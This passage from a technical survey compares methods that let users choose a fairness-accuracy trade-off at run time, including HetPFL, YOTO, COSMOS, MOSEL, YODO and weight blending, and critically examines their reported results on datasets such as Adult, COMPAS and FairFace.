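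For the local fronts, HetPFL changes how often each bank draws each preference during training. It measures how much the hypervolume would shrink without the model for a given preference, then draws the preferences that contribute most more often. For the global front, the banks send their hypernetworks to the server after the last round. Another small network takes a preference vector and returns one weight per bank, and the server uses these weights to blend the hypernetworks into one. A bank whose hypernetwork handles accuracy-heavy requests well can thus get more weight when a user makes such a request.

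Ye and Tang evaluated both systems at 1,000 preferences and scored them by error rate and demographic parity:

| Dataset | PraFFL, local | HetPFL, local | PraFFL, global | HetPFL, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.716 | 0.827 |
| COMPAS | 0.599 | 0.623 | 0.613 | 0.626 |
| Bank | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Adult | 0.766 | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.846 |

The local gains are small and the global gains are large on two datasets. On Adult, Agnosticfair's hypervolume was 0.780 locally and 0.783 globally, which beat PraFFL on both measures and almost equalled HetPFL locally. On the synthetic data, PraFFL and HetPFL had nearly the same global hypervolume with 10 clients (0.807 and 0.808), but with 300 clients PraFFL's fell to 0.621 while HetPFL's was 0.813.

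Most of the improvement on Adult came from blending, which raised the global score from 0.750 to 0.846 without the new way of drawing preferences. On COMPAS, blending alone reached 0.639, better than the full system's 0.626. Ye and Tang observe that HetPFL favoured the ends of the COMPAS front and neglected the middle. The hypervolume rule makes this likely. Among the models A, B and C, removing C would reduce the hypervolume by 0.036 and removing A by 0.018, but removing B would reduce it by only 0.0024. A system guided by these numbers would give little weight to compromises like B, even if many users wanted them.

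HetPFL is also less private than PraFFL. The banks send the server their hypernetworks and the features of every applicant, and the blending step also needs the applicants' outcomes. Ye and Tang regard sending features instead of raw records as a common way to limit the privacy risk.

Another weakness of the blending step is that it doesn't guarantee global fairness, because it averages losses that each bank computes on its own customers. As with the two bank branches, every bank can have a gap of zero while the gap over all their applicants is large. This can happen even when all the banks use one model, if the bank with the stronger applicants also serves more of group 1. A regulator who wants a small gap over all applicants would have to measure it on the pooled decisions.

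## How can an ordinary network take the preference as an input?

A preference-conditioned network, which is simpler than a hypernetwork, is an ordinary classifier that takes the preference as an extra input alongside the applicant's details. It can approve an applicant at one preference setting and refuse them at another without any change to its weights. All preferences share almost all the weights, so the network is hardly larger than a plain classifier. Designs differ in where the preference enters the network and in the loss that training minimises, and both choices affect which trade-offs between fairness and accuracy a user can obtain.

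### Scaling and shifting features

Dosovitskiy and Djolonga developed an early design, *You Only Train Once* (YOTO), for image models rather than for fairness. It replaced several models, each trained for different loss weights, with a single model. Image compression is a typical use. Better quality means a larger file, so a developer minimizes a weighted sum of a quality loss and a size loss, and would normally train a new network for each choice of weights.

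In *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, Dosovitskiy (2020) describes the alternative, in which the program draws random loss weights for each training example and uses them both to combine the losses and as an input to the network. If the weights varied but the network didn't receive them, it couldn't match its output to them and would learn a single average compromise.

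Taufiq and colleagues adapted YOTO to fairness. The user sets one number, $\lambda$, which multiplies the fairness loss. At zero only accuracy counts, and larger values favour fairness. Training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over randomly drawn values of $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\Big[\ell_{\text{error}}(\theta,\lambda) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{gap}}(\theta,\lambda)\Big]$$

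Both losses depend on $\lambda$ because the network's decisions do. For any single $\lambda$ this is linear scalarization, with a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on error.

The setting enters through a special layer. Let $z$ be the list of features that the network has computed partway through. A small extra network turns $\lambda$ into a list of scales $s$ and a list of shifts $b$, one of each per feature, and the layer outputs

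$$z' = s(\lambda) \odot z + b(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. This operation is known as feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM.

Suppose one feature summarises an applicant's income and another summarises the neighbourhood, which partly reveals the applicant's group. For an applicant with $z = (2, 3)$, scales of (1, 1) leave the features unchanged, while scales of (1, 0.2) give (2, 0.6). A network could learn to use the first pair of scales for small $\lambda$ and the second for large $\lambda$, and so rely less on the neighbourhood when the user wants more fairness. In a real network the features rarely have such clear meanings, and training sets the scales without anyone having to interpret the features.

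It would be simpler to append $\lambda$ to the applicant's details as another column. But *Feature-wise transformations* shows that appending a value is equivalent to adding a shift. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$, the matrix splits into one part for the applicant's details $x$ and one for the setting:

$$W \begin{pmatrix} x \\ \lambda \end{pmatrix} = W_x\, x + W_\lambda\, \lambda$$

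The last term is the same for every applicant, so it shifts a feature by the same amount for all of them. Suppose a feature equals 1 for one applicant and 3 for another. Shifting by −1 gives 0 and 2, which still differ by 2, while multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.5 and 1.5, which differ by 1. A shift can still switch a feature off in networks whose units output zero for negative inputs, since a shift of −3 leaves both applicants at zero. Later layers can also combine many shifted features to imitate scaling. Appending is therefore less direct than FiLM, but it isn't necessarily less powerful in a network with several layers.

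Taufiq and colleagues cite a proof by Dosovitskiy and Djolonga that one conditioned model can match separately trained ones if it has enough capacity. Such a network can act as a separate classifier at each value of $\lambda$, so the average loss is lowest when the loss at each value is lowest. But a real network has to share its weights between settings, so an update that helps one setting may harm another, and the network may need to be wider than one trained for a single setting.

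In Taufiq and colleagues' experiments on tables, photographs and text, a YOTO model took about 105 minutes to train. The 40 separate networks they trained for each curve took about 100 minutes each, or about 4,000 minutes in total. The YOTO model's trade-offs were broadly in line with those of the separate networks, although on the Adult dataset some separate networks did better under two of the three fairness measures. Taufiq and colleagues also used the YOTO model to build confidence intervals for the best achievable curve.

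### Appending the preference

In *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, Ruchte and Grabocka (2021) use the simpler method, COSMOS, which appends the whole preference vector to the input. For tables, it adds one column per objective. For images, a small network expands the preference into a grid the size of the image, which the classifier receives as extra colour channels.

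At each training step, COSMOS draws a random preference vector $r$, as the hypernetworks do, and combines all the losses into one number. It therefore needs only one backward pass, however many objectives there are, whereas EPO and multiple-gradient descent need the gradient of each loss separately.

Ruchte and Grabocka add a term to the weighted sum because linear scalarization tends to produce a narrow front, on which many different preferences lead to similar models. Writing $\ell$ for the list of losses and $\kappa$ for the strength of the new term, COSMOS minimises the average of

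$$r \cdot \ell \;-\; \kappa\, \frac{r \cdot \ell}{\lVert r \rVert\, \lVert \ell \rVert}$$

The fraction is the same cosine as in PHN-HVI, and it pushes the models for different preferences towards losses in different directions.

The three models from earlier show what the extra term can do. Their error and gap are A (0.10, 0.20), B (0.16, 0.14) and C (0.20, 0.02). If we treat these values as losses, COSMOS gives them these scores:

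| Preference (error, gap) | Strength $\kappa$ | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.110 | C |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | −0.040 | −0.050 | −0.045 | B |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.182 | A |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.001 | −0.006 | −0.018 | C |

With equal preferences, the cosine term selects B, which linear scalarization can't select with any weights. But with nine-tenths of the preference on error, it selects C, the least accurate of the three. This is because the cosine is largest when the losses are in the same proportions as the preference numbers, so a large number for error favours models whose error is large compared with their gap. In the weighted sum, a large number for error pushes the error down, so the two parts of the objective conflict here.

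Which part of the objective dominates depends on $\kappa$ and on the size of the losses. Ruchte and Grabocka set $\kappa$ to 0.01 in their fairness experiments and to 2 or 8 on overlaid pairs of images. The cosine term was crucial for the width of the front on the images but mattered less for fairness. They find this plausible because the two fairness losses differ greatly in scale. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, COSMOS is close to plain linear scalarization with the preference as an input. Celik and colleagues prove that a strong cosine term can lead to models that aren't Pareto stationary.

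### COSMOS on fairness data and on CelebA

Ruchte and Grabocka tested COSMOS on Adult, COMPAS and Default with groups defined by sex. The losses were cross-entropy and a smooth stand-in for the equal opportunity gap. The classifier had hidden layers of 60 and 25 units. They evaluated it at 25 evenly spread preferences and averaged the results over five runs. The training times and numbers of weights below are for Adult.

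| Method | Adult hypervolume | COMPAS hypervolume | Default hypervolume | Seconds | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* | 2.90 | 2.15 | 3.10 | 539 | 6,000 per network |
| Hypernetwork, linear | 3.34 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 23 | 716,000 |
| Hypernetwork, EPO | 3.34 | 3.71 | 3.11 | 59 | 716,000 |
| COSMOS | 3.34 | 3.72 | 3.12 | 31 | 7,000 |

COSMOS matched Navon and colleagues' hypernetworks with about one-hundredth of the weights. It still trained more slowly than the linear hypernetwork, and Ruchte and Grabocka point out that graphics processors handle very small networks inefficiently.

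The near-identical hypervolumes are weak evidence about the middle of the front. Ruchte and Grabocka used the reference point (2, 2), which is far from any sensible model. A network that predicts a probability of 0.5 for everyone has a cross-entropy of 0.69 and no gap, so it would score about 2.6 without learning anything. (*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* scored only 2.15 on COMPAS, which suggests that training went wrong.) A single model with a cross-entropy of 0.33 and no gap would score 3.34, as much as any front in the Adult column. Two systems could therefore offer very different trade-offs and get almost the same score.

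A larger test used CelebA and EfficientNet-B4, an image network with about 18 million weights. Training COSMOS took 3.30 hours, 7 per cent longer than the 3.08 hours for an ordinary network. Training 25 separate ordinary networks would take about 77 hours. Ruchte and Grabocka didn't run the hypernetworks on this task because they estimated that these would need about 100 times as many weights as the classifier. That estimate is for a plain hypernetwork, and one that uses the chunking described earlier would need far fewer.

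The two objectives in the CelebA test, however, were to recognise two attributes of the same face, such as a goatee and a moustache. Neither objective involves fairness, and a network can improve at both together. COSMOS had an error rate of 3.5 per cent on an easy pair and 25.3 per cent on a hard pair, compared with 3.2 and 24.7 per cent for networks trained on one attribute each. With ten attributes and equal preferences, it made more errors than those networks on nine of them, and its error rate for lipstick was 8.9 per cent instead of 6.6. The 7 per cent is therefore good evidence about training time, but not about how well COSMOS handles a conflict between accuracy and fairness in a large network.

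### Splitting the network in two

In COSMOS, the preference passes through every layer. Celik and colleagues proposed MOSEL (Multi-Objective Stackelberg Efficient Learning), which uses the preference only in its later layers. The first part of the network, with weights $\theta$, turns an applicant's details into features. The second part, with weights $\phi$, takes those features and the preference vector and outputs the decision. A bank could therefore compute each applicant's features once and rerun only the second part to compare preference settings.

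PraFFL, the federated system described earlier, also has a shared part and a preference part. It trains the shared part only for accuracy, while MOSEL uses the combined loss, so MOSEL's shared part can also learn to weaken features that make fairness harder to achieve.

For tabular data, Celik and colleagues used the same layers of 60 and 25 units as Ruchte and Grabocka and split the network after the first layer. They append the two preference numbers to that layer's 60 outputs. Each number connects to all 25 units in the next layer, which adds 50 weights to a network that has between 2,800 and 7,000. COSMOS appends the two numbers to the network's input, where each connects to 60 units, which adds 120 weights.

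The FairFace experiments used ResNet-34, an image network with about 21.3 million weights, and added a FiLM layer between its third and fourth stages. For each of 256 features, the layer computes one scale and one shift from the two preference numbers and a constant, which adds 256 × 2 × 3 = 1,536 weights.

Celik and colleagues found that on tabular data, a split just before the last layer came too late, because adding the preference there left too little capacity to use it. The last layer is a weighted sum, so by the equation for appending a value, the preference would add the same amount to every applicant's score. It could make the bank stricter or more lenient with everybody but could not change the order in which the bank ranks applicants, so it would have little effect on the gap between groups.

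The exact position of the split matters less in deep networks. On FairFace, four split points gave relative hypervolumes of 0.54 to 0.59 on test error. Celik and colleagues recommend using the last fifth to quarter of the network for the preference part.

### Training as a leader-follower game

Celik and colleagues describe training as a Stackelberg game. In such a game a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will then make the best possible reply. In MOSEL the preference part is the leader and the shared part is the follower. Let $S$ be the rule that combines the losses into one number for a given preference, such as linear scalarization. The problem is

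$$\min_{\phi}\ S\big(\ell(\theta^*, \phi);\, r\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ S\big(\ell(\theta, \phi);\, r\big)$$

for every preference $r$ that training may draw.

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the shared part after every small change to the preference part. MOSEL updates both at once, but gives the shared part, the follower, a larger learning rate so it stays close to its best reply. Celik and colleagues rely on a 2020 result by Fiez and colleagues, who showed that simultaneous updates can converge to a local solution of such a game if the leader moves slowly enough compared with the follower.

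For each batch of data, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw one preference vector $r$ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Run the batch through the shared part, then run the resulting features and $r$ through the preference part.
3. Compute the losses and combine them into the single number $S$.
4. Trace $S$ back through the whole network once.
5. Update both parts, usually with a learning rate ten times larger for the shared part:

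$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi S, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta S, \qquad \eta_\phi < \eta_\theta$$

The leader and the follower in the game minimise the same quantity, so their objectives don't conflict. In practice, MOSEL is ordinary training with two learning rates and the preference fed in partway through the network.

This keeps training fast. On CelebA, MOSEL took about as long as training with equal fixed weights, while multiple-gradient descent took three times as long and produced only one model.

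Celik and colleagues tested two rules for $S$, linear scalarization and a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarization. The second depends mainly on the larger weighted loss but also somewhat on the smaller one. The best value of each loss isn't known in advance, so MOSEL substitutes the lowest value seen so far in training.

### What Theorem 1 says

Theorem 1 states that any solution of the leader-follower problem is Pareto stationary for the original losses. The theorem requires $S$ to change smoothly and to rise whenever any one loss rises. The ordinary Chebyshev maximum fails the second condition because a small change in the smaller term does not change the maximum. This is one reason to use the smooth version.

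The proof takes three steps. First, let $\omega_i$ measure how strongly $S$ responds to loss $i$, rescaled so that the numbers sum to one. By the second condition they are all positive. Because the follower has made its best reply, a small change in $\theta$ can't reduce $S$, so

$$\sum_i \omega_i \nabla_\theta \ell_i = 0$$

Next, a change in the leader's weights $\phi$ affects $S$ both directly and by changing the follower's reply. The second effect is zero, because $S$ is already flat with respect to $\theta$. Since the leader has also made its best choice, the direct effect must be zero as well:

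$$\sum_i \omega_i \nabla_\phi \ell_i = 0$$

Both equations contain the same numbers $\omega_i$, so the same weighted average of the losses' gradients is zero for all the network's weights, which makes the model Pareto stationary by definition.

The theorem assumes that training has found an exact solution, in which one shared part is the best reply at every preference. This condition is hard for a network to meet, and even if it is met, a stationary model may be far from the true optimal front.

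The experiments on learning rates don't show whether the game matters in practice. On Adult, MOSEL's relative hypervolume on test error stayed between 0.845 and 0.853 when the follower's rate was 2 to 20 times the leader's, but fell to 0.807 at 50 times and 0.715 at 100 times. Celik and colleagues report no result for equal rates, which would show whether the follower needs to learn faster than the leader.

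### Which preferences to practise on

All three designs train on randomly drawn preferences, so a preference that is rarely drawn gets little training. MOSEL's results, in the table below, show how strong this effect can be. A lower Dirichlet parameter makes extreme preferences more common. The second column gives the share of draws in which one of two objectives gets at least 0.9 of the weight. The remaining columns give relative hypervolume on test error, where 1 is a perfect score.

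| Dirichlet parameter | Extreme draws | Adult, linear | Adult, Chebyshev | COMPAS, linear | COMPAS, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 0.838 | 0.683 | 0.434 | 0.563 |
| 1.2 | 15% | 0.774 | 0.525 | 0.161 | 0.558 |

On COMPAS with linear scalarization, raising the sampling parameter from 0.5 to 1.2 nearly collapsed the front. At 1.2, MOSEL's most accurate model had an equal opportunity gap of 0.335 and its fairest had 0.324, so moving the preference from one extreme to the other had almost no effect. The Chebyshev version was stable on COMPAS but degraded more than the linear one on Adult. A developer therefore has to tune the sampling for each dataset and scalarization, or at least check that the extreme preferences work.

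Celik and colleagues also argue that random preferences encourage the shared part to learn features that serve several objectives. Early in training, each step roughly multiplies a feature's strength by a factor that depends on how useful the feature is under the current preference. Suppose a feature useful to both objectives always gets a factor of 1, while a feature useful to only one gets 1.5 at one step and 0.5 at the next. The factors average 1 for both features, but after two steps the second feature has shrunk to 0.75 of its original strength. The more the preferences vary, the more the second feature shrinks.

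The argument suits recognising several attributes in one photograph better than it suits fairness. It assumes that the objectives depend on a common set of separate features and never push the same feature in opposite directions. Celik and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption does not hold in general for fairness.

### How well does conditioning work for fairness?

Celik and colleagues compared MOSEL with COSMOS at 25 evenly spaced preferences. They used Adult, COMPAS and Default, with groups defined by sex, and FairFace, where the classifier predicts gender and the groups are racial. They also tested a plain classifier that was trained only for accuracy and then given a separate decision threshold for each group.

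The scores below use the error rate and the equal opportunity gap on test data, averaged over five runs. A method's relative hypervolume is the share of the area between an ideal point and a worst point that its models dominate.

| Dataset | MOSEL, linear | MOSEL, Chebyshev | COSMOS | Plain classifier with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
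| Default | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| FairFace | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

On the three tabular datasets, linear MOSEL was ahead of COSMOS by at most 0.02, about as much as the scores varied between runs. The comparison also slightly favoured MOSEL, because Celik and colleagues tuned its learning rates on validation data but kept the published settings for COSMOS on these datasets. The Chebyshev version of MOSEL did worse than COSMOS on all three.

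FairFace is the only dataset with a large difference. COSMOS almost failed there, with an average of only two undominated models from 25 preferences, compared with about 11 for either version of MOSEL. One possible reason is that COSMOS adds the preference to the image, before all the layers of a pretrained network, so the signal may be too weak by the time it reaches the output. But COSMOS adds the preference in the same way on CelebA, where it did nearly as well as Chebyshev MOSEL, with a relative hypervolume of 0.536 compared with 0.556. The greater conflict between the objectives on FairFace may explain the failure, or Celik and colleagues may have chosen poor settings for COSMOS on this dataset.

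Conditioning adds little to the training time. On the tabular datasets, MOSEL took between 1.0 and 1.5 times as long as a plain classifier, which needed less than a minute. On FairFace, the linear version took 0.7 times as long, but its design is unlikely to explain the speedup because the network is larger. Celik and colleagues couldn't control which machines their jobs ran on, so small differences in time mean little.

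The range of useful choices is smaller than the hypervolumes suggest. On Adult, linear MOSEL's most accurate model had an error rate of 14.3 per cent and a gap of 0.106, while its fairest had an error rate of 21.1 per cent and a gap of 0.009. A classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would have no gap and an error rate of about 24 per cent, only about three percentage points worse than the fairest model.

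In a test on text, MOSEL's fairest setting may have produced a useless classifier. Celik and colleagues used MOSEL with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments in a sample of 100,000. The most accurate setting had an accuracy of 92.2 per cent and a gap of 0.037, while the fairest had an accuracy of 88.7 per cent and almost no gap. A filter that flagged nothing would also have no gap. The fairest setting's accuracy was nearly identical for three different splits of the network, at 88.68, 88.69 and 88.70 per cent, as one would expect if the filter had stopped flagging comments.

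The COMPAS scores need even more caution. MOSEL's most accurate models were wrong about only 2 per cent of defendants, whereas the COMPAS models that Taufiq and colleagues discuss have accuracies between 62 and 66 per cent. Nobody can predict new arrests almost perfectly from the information in this dataset, so one of the input columns probably reveals the outcome. Ruchte and Grabocka's hypervolume of 3.72 on COMPAS is possible only with a cross-entropy of 0.14 or less, so their data probably had the same problem, and Celik and colleagues largely followed their set-up. The plain classifier's lead on COMPAS may not hold when models have to predict rearrest without such a column.

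Even without COMPAS, the table is weak evidence that conditioning produces better trade-offs than a plain classifier with group thresholds. Linear MOSEL was far ahead on Adult, but the methods tied on Default. On FairFace, the Chebyshev version led by 0.026, less than the variation between runs, and the linear version was slightly behind. The Adult result may also reflect how Celik and colleagues set the thresholds. They gave both groups the same target for the share of truly positive cases to approve and varied that target, so they never aimed for a compromise that leaves part of the gap. Most of the resulting models had a small gap and a high error rate.

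MOSEL looks better when scored on the surrogate losses it was trained to minimise. By that measure, its better version beat the plain classifier on all four datasets, with 0.998 against 0.808 on FairFace and 0.930 against 0.881 on COMPAS. On error rates and actual gaps, most of the FairFace lead disappeared and the COMPAS lead reversed. So some of what conditioning gains in training only improves the surrogate losses, and the people affected by the decisions would never notice it.

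There is stronger evidence that conditioning gives users more options. On Adult, linear MOSEL produced about 21 undominated models, compared with 6 for the thresholds. On Default it produced 15, compared with 4, but on FairFace the thresholds produced slightly more, 12 to 11. Unlike group thresholds, conditioned networks also don't require an applicant's group to make a decision. A bank that isn't allowed to use that information has a reason to prefer conditioning even where the two methods score the same.

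## Can a user choose the trade-off by blending two sets of weights?

A classifier can store two complete sets of weights, one favouring accuracy and the other fairness, and decide using a weighted average of the two. Han and colleagues built You Only Debias Once (YODO) on this idea. In their tests, one YODO network offered mostly the same trade-offs as 20 separately trained models. YODO's weights change with the user's preference, unlike those of a network that takes the preference as an input. It is in effect a very simple hypernetwork, because the weights it produces move along a straight line as the preference changes.

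### How YODO trains the line

Call the two sets of weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. The user picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier uses the blend

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\omega_1 + \alpha\,\omega_2$$

If a particular weight is 2.0 in the first set and 1.0 in the second, a user who picks 0.3 gets 1.7. Training looks for the two sets that minimise the average loss over all blends:

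$$\min_{\omega_1,\,\omega_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Big[\ell_{\text{error}}(\theta(\alpha)) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{gap}}(\theta(\alpha))\Big]$$

The error loss is cross-entropy. For demographic parity, the gap loss is the difference between the two groups' average scores, which is the sigmoid surrogate described earlier. Each batch of data goes through four steps:

1. Draw $\alpha$ at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
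2. Blend the two sets of weights and run the batch through the blended network.
3. Compute the error loss plus $\alpha$ times the gap loss, and find its gradient $g$ with respect to the blended weights.
4. Update the first set using $(1-\alpha)g$ and the second using $\alpha g$.

When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the gap has little weight in the loss, and the first set receives a gradient nine times as large as the second set's. The first set therefore learns mostly from batches where accuracy dominates, and the second from batches where the gap matters more. Both updates use scaled copies of the same gradient, so only one backward pass through the network is needed.

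Even at $\alpha = 1$, the gap counts only as much as the error, so no blend is trained to minimise the gap alone. A developer who wants a fairer model at $\alpha = 1$ can multiply the gap loss by a constant. Han and colleagues tried constants from 1 to 5 and found that larger ones widened the range of available gaps but raised the error rate. They preferred 1 for tabular data and photographs, and 2 or more for toxic comments.

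If the two sets of weights became identical, moving $\alpha$ would change nothing. YODO therefore adds a penalty, with strength $\beta$, on the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\beta\,\frac{(\omega_1 \cdot \omega_2)^2}{\lVert\omega_1\rVert^2\,\lVert\omega_2\rVert^2}$$

The fraction is 1 when the two sets point in the same or opposite directions, and 0 when they are at right angles. Large sets of random starting weights are already nearly at right angles, so the penalty mainly keeps them that way during training. The penalty doesn't guarantee a wide choice of trade-offs, because two networks with very different weights can still make the same decisions.

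A bank needs the doubled memory only while it wants to switch between settings. The blended network is the same size and speed as an ordinary one, so a bank that settles on one setting can keep that blend and delete the two original sets of weights.

### One line against 20 models

Han and colleagues tested YODO on the CelebA photographs and four tabular datasets: Adult, KDD Census (299,285 census records from 1994 and 1995), and ACS-Income and ACS-Employment, which come from newer census surveys. They defined groups by gender or age in CelebA, by gender alone in ACS-Employment, and by gender or race in the other three datasets. For comparison, they trained 20 separate models, each with a different fixed weight on the gap loss, from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

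YODO's front matched that of the 20 models in most of the plots, for both the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. On ACS-Income and CelebA, raising $\alpha$ gradually increased the error rate and narrowed the parity gap, as it should. In a CelebA test where the classifier predicted whether a face was attractive, raising $\alpha$ narrowed the gap by lowering the average score for women and raising it for men.

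Training one YODO network took 36 per cent longer on average than training one fixed model:

| Dataset | One fixed model, seconds | YODO, seconds | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.58 | 38% |
| KDD Census | 3.78 | 4.99 | 32% |
| ACS-Income | 3.93 | 6.09 | 55% |
| ACS-Employment | 3.53 | 4.25 | 20% |

By these figures, 100 fixed models for ACS-Employment would take about 353 seconds, compared with 4.25 for YODO. The paper's abstract gives 425 seconds for the fixed models and 3.53 for YODO, apparently because it swaps the times for YODO and a single fixed model.

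The evidence on quality is less precise than on speed. Han and colleagues compare the fronts by eye and report no hypervolumes. They also use one symbol for both the gap in decisions and the gap in average scores, so it is unclear which gap the plots show. Their comparison doesn't include hypernetworks or networks that take the preference as an input, so it can't show whether blending weights is better than those designs.

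On Adult, KDD Census and CelebA, some blends had both lower error and better fairness than a classifier trained only for accuracy. Han and colleagues attribute this to the wider region of weight space that training a line explores. Chance may also contribute, since the line offers many blends to compare with one plain classifier. The plain classifier may also not have reached its best accuracy on Adult and KDD Census, where training lasted only two passes through the data.

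### Why a straight line can miss the front

Suppose a network has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and two losses:

$$\ell_1 = x^2 + 4y^2, \qquad \ell_2 = 4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$$

The first loss is lowest at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). If a developer trains one network for each loss and averages their weights, they get (0.5, 0.5), where both losses are 1.25. But minimizing the equally weighted sum of the two losses gives (0.8, 0.2), where both losses are 0.8.

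The first loss depends mainly on $y$ and the second mainly on $x$. A good compromise therefore puts $y$ near 0, which keeps the first loss low, and $x$ near 1, which keeps the second low. A blend can't do this because $\alpha$ moves both weights by the same proportion. Every point on the line except its two ends is dominated.

Unlike in the case of model B, the front here doesn't bulge away from the origin, so linear scalarization can reach all of it. The difficulty is that the best settings lie on a curve in weight space. Toure, Auger and colleagues (2018), in *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems*, give a formula for this curve when both losses are quadratic. For the two losses here, with weight $t$ on the second, it is

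$$x = \frac{4t}{1+3t}, \qquad y = \frac{t}{4-3t}$$

They also prove that the curve becomes a straight segment if the two losses have proportional Hessians. The Hessians would be proportional here if, for example, both losses were four times as sensitive to $y$ as to $x$.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, worked out how much a straight line between the two optima can lose. Let $\mu$ be the user's weight on the second loss, and let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two losses' curvatures along any one weight. Let $\Delta$ be how much each loss rises between its own optimum and the other's, assuming the rise is the same for both. The best blend's weighted loss exceeds the true minimum by at most

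$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta$$

In the example, $M$ is 4, $\Delta$ is 5 and $\mu$ is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.45, exactly the difference between 1.25 and 0.8. The limit would be 0.14 if $M$ were 2 and 0.84 if $M$ were 10. The proof assumes quadratic losses that curve along the same axes, which is a reasonable approximation only when the two networks' weights are close together.

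Giving each weight its own blending number would remove the loss. With 0.8 for $x$ and 0.2 for $y$, blending (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the optimum. But the right numbers depend on the curvature for every weight, which is hard to compute for a network with billions of weights.

### Why it helps to train the ends together

The ends of the line don't have to be at the two optima. Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2022), in *Pareto Manifold Learning*, trained the ends jointly, using much the same procedure as YODO. Their basic objective is the average of $(1-\alpha)\ell_1 + \alpha\ell_2$ over randomly drawn blends. If every $\alpha$ is equally likely, the best ends for the example are about (0.36, −0.09) and (1.09, 0.64). The line between them passes much closer to the curve. The table gives the weighted loss of the best blend on each line:

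| Weight on the second loss | Ends trained separately | Ends trained together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.938 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| 0.5 | 1.250 | 0.826 | 0.800 |

Joint training removes almost all of the excess loss in the middle, but a user who cares only about the first loss gets a loss of 0.165 instead of zero. Drawing extreme values of $\alpha$ more often would reduce the loss at the ends, at the expense of some of the improvement in the middle.

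Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that for any finite list of continuous functions, some sufficiently large network has two sets of weights that can be blended to approximate each function as closely as desired, with a suitable blend for each. In principle, the straight line between two sets of weights can therefore approximate a whole set of Pareto optimal classifiers. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this line, or that the classifiers will appear along it in a useful order.

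To encourage the right order, Dimitriadis and colleagues try several blends on each batch. They can add a penalty whenever a blend nearer to one task's end does worse on that task than a blend farther away. YODO draws only one blend per batch and has no such penalty, so a developer should check that the gap shrinks as $\alpha$ rises. The experiments by Dimitriadis and colleagues don't establish how well their method handles fairness. On census data, for instance, the two tasks were to predict a person's age and education, and neither loss measured a gap between groups.

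Han and colleagues tested joint training on fairness. When they trained an accurate network and a fair one separately, an equal blend of the two had a high error rate. Curvature may not be the only reason, because two networks that start from different random weights can store similar features in different units, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated features.

### Blending models that share a starting point

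Blending separately trained networks can work if both start from the same pretrained model, because their weights then tend to stay close together. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-7B for different rewards, such as the completeness and the factual accuracy of a summary, and blended their weights. They compared the blends with models trained one at a time for different mixtures of the two rewards. By hypervolume, the blends were slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. The blends did less well when the rewards conflicted strongly, as accuracy and fairness often do.

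Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, measured what blending does to group fairness gaps. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to detect hate speech using each demographic subgroup's data. They then added all the resulting changes to the original weights $\theta_0$ with a common strength $\lambda$:

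$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_g (\theta_g - \theta_0)$$

For the gender subgroups, accuracy peaked at a strength of about 0.2, where the fairness gaps were relatively large. Above 0.3, accuracy stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned on everyone's data, while the demographic parity gap shrank. The equalized odds gap, which compares groups' true and false positive rates, also shrank.

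Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the blend improved fairness for five of seven gender subgroups but only three of eight racial subgroups. The researchers also tried adding one subgroup's changes to a model already fine-tuned on everyone. Adding the changes for men steadily reduced both gaps, but adding those for Native Americans increased them, although accuracy barely changed.

$\lambda$ is therefore a less dependable control than YODO's $\alpha$. None of the copies learned to reduce a gap, and a strength of zero gives the user the original model, which may not be fair. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a limit on the parity gap that tightens as the subgroups' strengths approach an equal balance. But they assume that the balanced model has no parity gap, so the result can't show that blending removes one.

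*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite operation. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to behave with bias, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. The user can again adjust a single number, but the subtraction targets whatever bias the copy learned, which may not match the gap a regulator measures.

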